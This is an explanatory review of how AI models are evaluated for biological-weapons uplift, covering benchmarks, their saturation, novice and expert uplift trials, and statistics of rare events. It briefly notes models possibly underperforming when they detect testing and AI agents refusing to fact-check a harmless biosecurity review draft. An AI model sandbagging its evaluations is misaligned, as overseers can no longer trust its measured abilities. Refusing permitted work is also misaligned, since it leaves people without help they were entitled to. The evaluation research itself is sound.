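# Testing AI models for catastrophic capabilities before any catastrophe: the case of biological weapons

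## What would it mean to test for a catastrophe that has not happened?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release for abilities that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also run tests. Biological weapons get particular attention because a virus can spread far beyond the people it first infects. By July 2025, all the safety frameworks that leading AI developers had published mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

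Nobody can directly test whether a model makes a mass-casualty attack more likely. A direct test would give the model to half of a group of would-be attackers, withhold it from the other half, and compare how many people each half killed. Law and ethics forbid that, and waiting for real attacks is hardly better, because there are so few. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Many such incidents are hoaxes or threats, and the only one on the list that killed anyone was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Another count, in *From pandemics to preparedness*, is 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019. No mass-casualty attack made with a model's help is publicly known.

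Evaluators therefore rely on proxy tests, permissible tasks that take the place of a harmful one that nobody may stage.

### Two meanings of "testable"

People who ask whether catastrophic capabilities are testable may want to know whether evaluators can measure a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. Or they may want to know whether anyone can tell, before any harm occurs, that the measurement is good.

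Measuring what a model can do is hard but fairly ordinary work. Evaluators can ask the model questions, or give it to some volunteers and not to others, and score the results. A second team can repeat the test and check whether the scores match. Whether those scores have anything to do with attacks is a question of validity, the degree to which a test measures and predicts what people think it does. A weather forecaster can check forecasts of a 30% chance of rain by looking back over a few hundred such days to see whether it rained on about 30% of them, but an evaluator who reports that a model raises the risk of a biological attack has no comparable record to check.

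JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, addressed this problem in 2009. Its report *Rare Events* argues that no one can validate a predictive model of an event that has never occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon." There are too few past cases to check such a model against, and terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adapt to what defenders do.

The panel advised working on smaller pieces of the problem that researchers can test. AI evaluators do roughly this. A trial with a few dozen or a few hundred volunteers can provide evidence on whether a model helps a beginner write a better plan or get further in a laboratory. Combining such results to assess the whole problem is difficult because it requires assumptions about real attackers, and no trial has included them.

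One way to estimate the risk of a large attack that has not happened is to extrapolate from the smaller attacks that have. The JASON panel tried this with terrorism in general. Using a published curve fitted to 9,101 terrorist events, it put the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 at about 7% over the following decade. That figure assumes that small and large attacks follow the same statistical pattern, and the panel warned against trusting the curve for weapons absent from the data, such as nuclear ones. Much the same problem applies to an engineered epidemic. Orlitsky, a speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), went further and said that prediction is impossible for an event such as a nuclear war, which either happens or does not. That may be right mathematically, but a developer still has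 to decide whether to release a model, with or without an estimate of the risk.

### From intent to harm

Several things have to go right for an attacker before many people die. Someone must form the intent, plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent and release it without the police stepping in. The release must then actually cause harm. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, divide the chain more finely and recommend that researchers specify, before a study begins, which links it covers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

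The chances multiply along the chain. If five links remain and an attacker has a 50% chance at each, given success at the one before, the whole attempt has about a 3% chance. A model that made one link certain would double that to about 6%. But if one link has a 1% chance, even perfect help with the other four couldn't raise the whole above 1%. So a model can help greatly with one part of the work and make little difference to the outcome. Recent evidence roughly fits this pattern. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts large uplift in information with low and uncertain uplift across the full chain. The tests on the information side are saturated, meaning models score so high that the tests no longer separate them.

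A simple model turns the chain into a quantity:

**expected harm per year = number who try × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage if it succeeds**

As an invented example, if ten people a year attempt a biological attack, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. This is an average of about 99 years in which nobody dies and one in which 100,000 people do.

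Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers into a longer version of this formula for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The formula has six factors: the number of people with the necessary education and money, their success rate in the laboratory, their success rate in not getting caught, the share who would want to do it, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. Righetti then supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a known virus by 10 percentage points, and also helped with operational planning. The estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% ranges for the yearly chance are very wide, 0.02% to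 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after, and they overlap. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) reviewed the estimates and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%.

Righetti also graded the evidence behind each factor. The evidence is good for the number of capable people and the severity of epidemics, but poor for laboratory success, the share who would want to attack, and the chance that a release spreads. Trials with volunteers can improve the estimates of laboratory and operational success, but not the estimate of how many people want to cause an epidemic.

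Much of the disagreement is about that last number. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Perhaps hardly anyone with the skill wants to carry out an attack, in which case a model that spreads the skill would add few attackers. Or perhaps the people who want to attack lack the skill, and such a model would remove their main obstacle. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that with so few cases in history, it is hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier.

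Changing one factor also changes others. Righetti assumes that more people would try if laboratory work were easier, and doubles the yearly rate of attempts among capable science graduates from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Righetti also roughly estimates that only 8% of those who put in a first month of effort would keep going for a year, so a model that helped only the most persistent would help few people.

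### Uplift, and five times what?

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Because a person's first attempt at a task affects their second, most trials compare two similar groups. If *p₀* is the success rate without the model and *p₁* is the rate with it, researchers can report uplift as a difference, *p₁ − p₀*, or as a ratio, *p₁ ÷ p₀*. The two can give very different impressions of the same result.

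| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 4 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | 80 points | 800 |
| 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 10 points | 100 |

The first two rows both show a fivefold increase in the chance of success, but one adds 200 times as many successes as the other. The third row has a ratio that few people would find alarming, yet it adds 25 times as many successes as the first. The added expected harm equals the number who try, times (*p₁ − p₀*), times the damage, so it depends on the difference between the two probabilities rather than their ratio.

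Ratios have other problems. If half the comparison group already succeeds, no model can more than double the success rate. The ratio is undefined if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, a familiar problem in medical statistics. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* cites a standard recommendation to report only the difference in success rates in that case.

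The phrase also appears in estimates of harm itself. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models acquired several hypothetical abilities, which is again a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. A fivefold result in a trial does not imply a fivefold increase in real-world risk, because laboratory skill is only one of several things needed to cause an outbreak. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

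Every figure for uplift also depends on the baseline, meaning the tools that the comparison group may use. Anthropic gave its comparison group basic internet resources, and Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a conventional search engine. In the trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection instead compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, another company's model, to judge what releasing Beam would add to the risk. That is a reasonable question but a different one, because a model might offer a great deal of uplift over a search engine and none over a rival that people can already use. If every developer measures against the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

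Who takes part also matters. A novice has little or no relevant training and an expert has doctoral-level or equivalent experience, but the exact definitions vary between studies. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college course in a field such as microbiology and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. State programmes differ from both groups. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, note that well-equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

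All of this is harder to define in biology. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) pointed to uncertain data and to the role of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. This leaves so much room for interpretation that researchers could easily choose a standard after seeing the results. Gupta and colleagues want them to set the baseline and the decision rule beforehand, and to call uplift "material" only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

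### Why quiet years prove little

People often reply that chatbots have been around for some years and nothing terrible has happened. How much does that show?

If attacks occur at random at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is *e*^(−*rn*). The 95% upper limit on *r* is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. Three years without an attack are therefore compatible, at this level of confidence, with an average rate of one attack a year. Thirty years without an attack would lower the limit to one a decade.

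Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and they use it when a feared side effect has not appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds two questions for anyone who reports zero events: how thorough was the search, and how long did it last? For biological attacks, the answer to the first question is mixed. People would notice a large epidemic, though not necessarily its origin, but an attempt that someone abandoned in a garage may leave no trace.

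The long history of bioterrorism points to a rate far below the upper limit of one attack a year, but a few years without an attack rule out little by themselves. Righetti's figures for the annual risk are 0.15% and 1.0%. Lowering the upper limit to 1.0% would take 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to 0.15% would take 2,000. If models had raised the risk from the lower figure to the higher, a few years without an attack could not reveal it. These calculations also assume a constant rate, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. New models arrive every few months, so the absence of an attack in 2023 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

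### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers cannot wait for a record of catastrophes to accumulate, so they commit to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which they will adopt stronger safeguards. Safeguards limit misuse and include filters that block dangerous answers and controls on who gets access. A test can then either rule out a dangerous capability, by showing that a model lacks it, or rule it in, by showing that the model has it.

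Evaluators can rule out catastrophic capabilities in weak models with little testing. If a model fails at questions that any attacker would need answered, they can reasonably skip the harder tests. This inference holds only if they made a serious effort at elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. A newer complication, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also raises, is that a model may underperform when it detects that it is being tested.

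Once a model passes the easy tests, developers can no longer use them to rule out dangerous capabilities, but a high score does not show that a person with the model could carry out an attack. Developers have been in this position since 2025, when Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since released models with extra safeguards for the same reason, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026). All three companies acted as a precaution, without having shown that their models could provide this help.

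Ruling a risk in takes more evidence than ruling it out. Under Righetti's proposal, the laboratory threshold would be met if a randomised trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete a demanding virology task over three months. Such a trial is slow and expensive, but researchers could run it and observe whether the threshold was met. Estimating deaths from the result would still depend on the formula.

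Less ambitious proxies are common. Some private tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) use stand-ins for harmful agents. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra included simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Replacing the dangerous part makes a test permissible but also less like the real task. Anthropic calls its written planning trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the persistence of a real attacker.

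The evidence on whether models bring a catastrophe closer is therefore piecemeal. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which evaluators score models, test what a model knows. Planning trials compare plans written by people with and without a model, and wet-lab trials have participants do physical laboratory work. Expert judgement and forecasts cover the steps that no trial can test. There are also a few reports from actual use. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), for example, describes the five worrying biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

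## What can written tests of a model's biological knowledge show?

Written exams, or benchmarks, are the cheapest proxy tests. In mid-2025 they made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), a critical survey by Ho and Berg for the research group Epoch AI.

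### Three exams

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, especially what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Many of the questions include images. SecureBio chose methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. The question writers also tried to ask only questions whose answers could not be found on the internet.

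Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and to get it right a test-taker must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. The experts averaged about 22%, even though the questions were in their own specialties.

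All-or-nothing marking pushes scores down. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. On the same assumption, a model that scores 61% judges each statement correctly about 91% of the time. So a model can score nearly three times as high as a virologist by being 17 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

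In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, even on questions from their own sub-fields.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover skills such as reading figures, handling DNA sequences and planning routine genetic work. For one part, the designers inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to spot them. Ho and Berg doubt that these invented errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

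The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its designers wanted a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, partly so that researchers could check whether they had made a model "unlearn" it. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz. They consider the VCT by far the most informative of the three tests about risk, because it covers practical know-how with viruses, while the other two mostly draw on published or textbook knowledge.

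### Scores and saturation

Models have improved quickly on all of these tests. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled, and Justen found that o3 scored about twice as high as virologists. The top models also beat the experts on the gene-cloning part of LAB-Bench without using tools.

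Ho and Berg judged that the commonly used parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated by June 2025, and that the VCT was the exception. A SecureBio researcher also called many biology tests "pretty much saturated" in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

VCT scores have kept rising. SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and measured 52%, above every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the latest figure, about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Justen measures progress past the experts as (model − expert) ÷ (1 − expert), so that 0 is expert level and 1 is a perfect score. The experts averaged 22%, so GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.39 ÷ 0.78, or 0.5.

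The model scored about the same on VCT-v2, a revised version that makes answers harder to guess using shortcuts, so shortcuts probably contributed little to its original score.

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes three further tests that SecureBio does not publish. One covers routine techniques in molecular biology, and another covers practical work with human pathogens that experts consider especially worrying. The third, World-Class Biology, has 96 open-ended questions on matters that only a handful of specialists know, and graders mark each answer against a list of things it must and must not contain. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all three, scoring 60% on the molecular biology test and 68% on World-Class Biology. Newer models do not always score higher on every test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the pathogen test but lower on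 the other two.

The VCT is not strictly saturated, since models still get about 39% of it wrong and their scores still differ. But comparison with human experts no longer helps evaluators distinguish one model from another, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra both outscored every expert. The answer key is also a problem. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes how scientists write the questions and, ideally, other scientists check them. When a model is more accurate than the checkers, it is hard to tell whether a "wrong" answer is the model's mistake or an error in the key.

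RAND, an American policy research institute that had compared more than 30 models in earlier analyses, has tried to work out which questions are still worth asking. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

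*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*))

If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, its answer gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about its ability. This is 0.25 when the model has an even chance and about 0.01 when it has a 99% chance, so a question that every model nearly always gets right provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one that models get right half the time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer give evaluators useful information. A harder group of tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated among difficult tasks that should, in theory, matter for real-world risk. A benchmark's average score can hide these differences when it combines a few dozen informative questions with hundreds of easy ones.

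Refusals complicate all of these scores. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer over 90% of SecureBio's pathogen test, so a grader who marked refusals as errors would conclude that it knew almost nothing. SecureBio therefore reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out refused questions, but the questions a model does answer may not be representative of the whole test. Developers also often supply versions of a model with the filters switched off. Models refuse some harmless requests too. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in a draft of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review of this same literature, nearly every model refused.

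### What a pass and a fail are worth

Low scores on written tests are better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger, because someone using a knowledgeable model must still ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do the physical work.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this asymmetry. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, in the sense that they would give an untrained attacker substantial help. Suppose also that 90% of dangerous models pass a written test, and that 50% of the others pass it too, because they know a lot of biology but are little use to an attacker in practice. Out of 100 models:

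| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not dangerous | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Of the 58 models that pass, 18 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 31%. Only 2 of the 42 that fail are dangerous, so a fail lowers the probability from 20% to about 5%.

Saturation makes a pass even weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. If 99% of dangerous models and 95% of the others pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only about 21%. A fail would lower it to about 5%, but only about 4 models in 100 would fail. The older benchmarks are now nearly this saturated for the strongest models.

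Poor elicitation makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model isn't dangerous. If refusals or clumsy prompting caused dangerous models to fail 40% of the time instead of 10%, a fail in the original example would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only to about 17%. That would hardly justify skipping further tests.

Evaluators could partly make up for a weak test by giving several independent ones. If a second test had the same pass rates as the first and were independent of it, passing both would raise the probability to about 45%. But biology benchmarks are unlikely to be independent. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, warn that 10 or 20 questions in a set may depend on the same underlying skill, so that a single improvement looks like many. Questions in different sets can also depend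 on the same skill.

A low average score on a written test can hide a dangerous capability. A model might fail 75% of the questions in a benchmark, but its correct answers might cover most of the knowledge needed for one weapons-related task. To rule out a capability, evaluators need to know which questions the model missed as well as how many.

### Does a model's score carry over to its user?

Benchmarks measure what a model can do alone, whereas uplift is how much more a person can do with its help. Zhang and colleagues, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI (a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers), tried to connect the two by giving benchmark questions to novices. They used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and SecureBio's unpublished tests.

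Ten people, most of them from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through 206 questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks without them. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to work with or without models. Participants with access could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The controls could use the internet, but not search engines' AI summaries.

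Participants had far more time than most earlier studies allowed. The limit was 90 minutes per question on four of the six question sets, four to six hours on the other two and on the shorter computing tasks, and 13 hours on a long virology exercise. Every half hour, participants recorded their best guess and their confidence in it.

Accuracy was about 5% for controls and a little over 17% for novices with models, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about three and a half. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. The gain is large on any of these measures, but most answers were still wrong.

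Novices with models did better than controls on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% against 5.1% on the VCT, and 41.3% against 10.4% on the pathogen test. The exception was the virology exercise, where controls scored 58% and novices with models 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. In that exercise, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper at the start, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model to find information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

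The researchers had scores on four of the benchmarks from experts who had worked without models, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three. The experts had scored 22.2% on the VCT and 31.0% on the pathogen test. In molecular biology, the experts did better than the assisted novices, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for questions on which the experts had spent 15 to 30. Extra time alone does not explain the gap between the assisted and unassisted novices, who worked under the same limits.

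Surprisingly, the models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, about twice the novices' score, and on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5% against the novices' 42.2%. The novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. About 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to conclude when different models gave conflicting answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

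A benchmark score overstates what a typical novice will get out of a model, at least at first. But novices fall short partly because they are inexperienced, which they can overcome, and partly because they are reluctant to trust the model, which may change as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 61% on the VCT unaided, so a person who only copied its answers would probably score far above the novices in this study.

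When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time and controls about 35%. An overconfident answer loses one mark on a written test, but in a laboratory it could set someone back weeks, and they would not know which step had failed.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hindered the work. The figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and those who mentioned no difficulty may never have had a question refused. This makes it weaker evidence about safeguards than a direct test would be.

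The study has other limits. Ten people did all the work on six of the eight sets, usually with two to a question, so the results for those sets depend heavily on how typical those ten were. Participants knew whether they had a model, since no placebo exists. A few found answers online to questions from two public benchmarks, and the researchers ended data collection early for one of those benchmarks. None of the tasks involved physical work.

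### The critics and the evaluators' replies

Ho and Berg mainly complain that outsiders cannot see what many evaluations measure. They cite a trial in which Anthropic scored people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, which would be 125%. It did not publish the marking scheme or explain whether scores could go above 100%. Some secrecy is reasonable because an attacker could learn from a detailed test, but disclosing the range of possible scores is unlikely to be dangerous. Ho and Berg add that companies have an incentive to test lightly or report little, because a worrying result means extra safety work.

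This criticism applies less to benchmarks than to other evaluations. Ho and Berg themselves say that only benchmarks allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. Outside groups can also run them. Ho and Berg had complained that in 2025 it was rare to know how one company's model performed on another's test. SecureBio now helps fill that gap by publishing scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. Its unpublished tests are still opaque, but they are kept private because a model may learn the answers in training once the questions are on the internet.

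The other objection in their survey is that making a virus takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and multiple-choice questions test neither. A laboratory trial in 2025 did not find the uplift for novices that scores on such questions might suggest, and Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Ho and Berg think sceptics can overstate this objection, because some tacit knowledge is judgement rather than manual skill, the VCT covers part of it, and many people already have access to a laboratory. They conclude that the evaluations of 2025 were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards because the tests could not rule this out.

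Peppin, Reuel and colleagues were more sceptical in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They reviewed the available research and found it immature, often speculative and weak in its methods. One early study lacked a comparison group with ordinary internet access, most samples were small, and the same contractor had taken part in three of the four trials they examined. They also objected that access to information is an early step in a long chain, and that no study had linked it to the later steps. They thought the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

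That last verdict applies to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and is weak evidence about those of 2026. The criticism of methods has held up better. Zhang and colleagues answer some of it with their internet-only controls, expert scores and long tasks, but they do not test the later links of the chain either. Benchmarks partly avoid the problem of small samples, because a model can take the same exam many times. SecureBio reported a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points on GPT-5.5's VCT score, so another run would give nearly the same result, but this precision does not show whether the score predicts harm.

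Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, devotes most of the 2026 review to the gap between what the evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Ackerman and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the choice of questions. They argue that existing benchmarks treat all attackers alike, although a state laboratory and a small terrorist cell would ask a model for very different things. They also argue that benchmarks neglect the non-biological parts of an attack, such as secrecy and the choice of a target. As far as they know, nobody who writes the questions has planned a biological attack.

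Benchmarks are usually defended as screening tests. Ackerman and colleagues cite a recommendation to use public benchmarks as a low-cost check alongside red-teaming, in which experts probe a model by hand. In the invented example above, 42 of the 100 models fail. Evaluators could skip an expensive trial for those 42, but they would miss two dangerous models. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the two could do. Screening is also most useful for weaker models and helps little with the leading ones, which pass nearly every test.

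Evaluators have responded with harder and more realistic tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which models must interpret raw experimental data, because older tests use tidy figures from scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Evaluators can also ask models to write instructions, but these take longer to mark than multiple-choice answers. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried an automated grader for such instructions at RAND and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

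One of OpenAI's newer tests does not depend on experts' answer keys. According to Turner, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked models to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Because the answers come from experiments, a model can in principle outdo every expert and still receive a meaningful score, and because the results were unpublished, it cannot have read them beforehand. However, 21 results are too few to measure small differences between models, and each additional result requires another experiment.

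## Do people plan attacks better with a model than without one?

Zhang and colleagues measured how much models help novices answer exam questions. An attacker has to do more, starting with a plan that covers everything from getting materials to releasing the agent. In a planning trial, evaluators ask volunteers to write such a plan for a fictional attack.

In a well-run trial, the organisers recruit people whose education resembles that of the attackers they worry about, and assign them to groups at random so that skill and diligence even out on average. One group gets the model, ideally a version that does not refuse, and the other gets only baseline tools, usually the internet. Everyone has the same number of hours and fills in the same form. Specialists then mark each plan against a detailed marking scheme without knowing which group wrote it, and the organisers compare the groups' scores.

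### The first trials found little

In 2024, RAND published an early trial that used models from the summer of 2023. It randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. According to Gupta and colleagues, who summarise the earlier studies, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

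OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, gave 50 experts and 50 students either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

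Neither result shows that the models were harmless, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a real effect than about raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priority in behavioural science. They recommend recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

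*n* ≈ 26 × (*σ* ÷ *δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *δ* is the difference to be detected. Suppose that scores on a 100-point rubric have a standard deviation of 20 points, an invented but plausible figure. Detecting a 10-point gain then takes about 104 people per group, and detecting a 40-point gain takes about seven. A trial with ten people per group would notice the 10-point gain only about one time in five.

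Small trials can detect large effects but can rarely rule out modest ones. Vaccaro and colleagues add that researchers who want to report "no difference" should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

### Anthropic's trials

Few developers ran planning trials in the following year. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, credited only Anthropic with one in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of seven AI companies.

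In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude without its safeguards but with its tools for longer reasoning and research. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

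Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Ho and Berg criticised the upper limit because it works out to a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative test for significant risk, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, has the same problem if it means the difference in scores, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. The lower limit worked out to a possible score, 70%. Opus 4 scored seven points below that, close enough that Anthropic would not rule out the danger, and the result contributed to its decision to release the model with stronger safeguards.

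A ratio from groups this small is imprecise. Anthropic gives the control score as 25% ± 13%. If that is a margin of error on the average, the true control score could be between 12% and 38%. With the Opus 4 score held at 63%, the uplift would then be between 1.7 and 5.3 times, a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. The 38-point gain is more reliable than the ratio, because a trial with ten people per group can detect a difference that large. But Anthropic doesn't mention random assignment or blind marking in its account of the trial, so some of the gap could come from who was in each group or from what the graders expected.

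Opus 4 helped people write much better plans, but every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough to stop the attempt if the plan were followed as written.

Anthropic later presented these results as an update to RAND's, arguing that models had become much better since 2023. They probably had, but the results are only roughly comparable because Anthropic also removed the safeguards, used a different rubric and recruited different people. Any of these changes could have widened the gap.

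### Trials with experts

In a second series of trials, Anthropic had biologists with doctoral-level training write a laboratory protocol for making a virus that is difficult to produce. Deloitte designed the rubric, which includes 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic reported the results in late 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. The control scores below are calculated from the other figures.

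| Model | Score with the model | Score with the internet alone | Ratio | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

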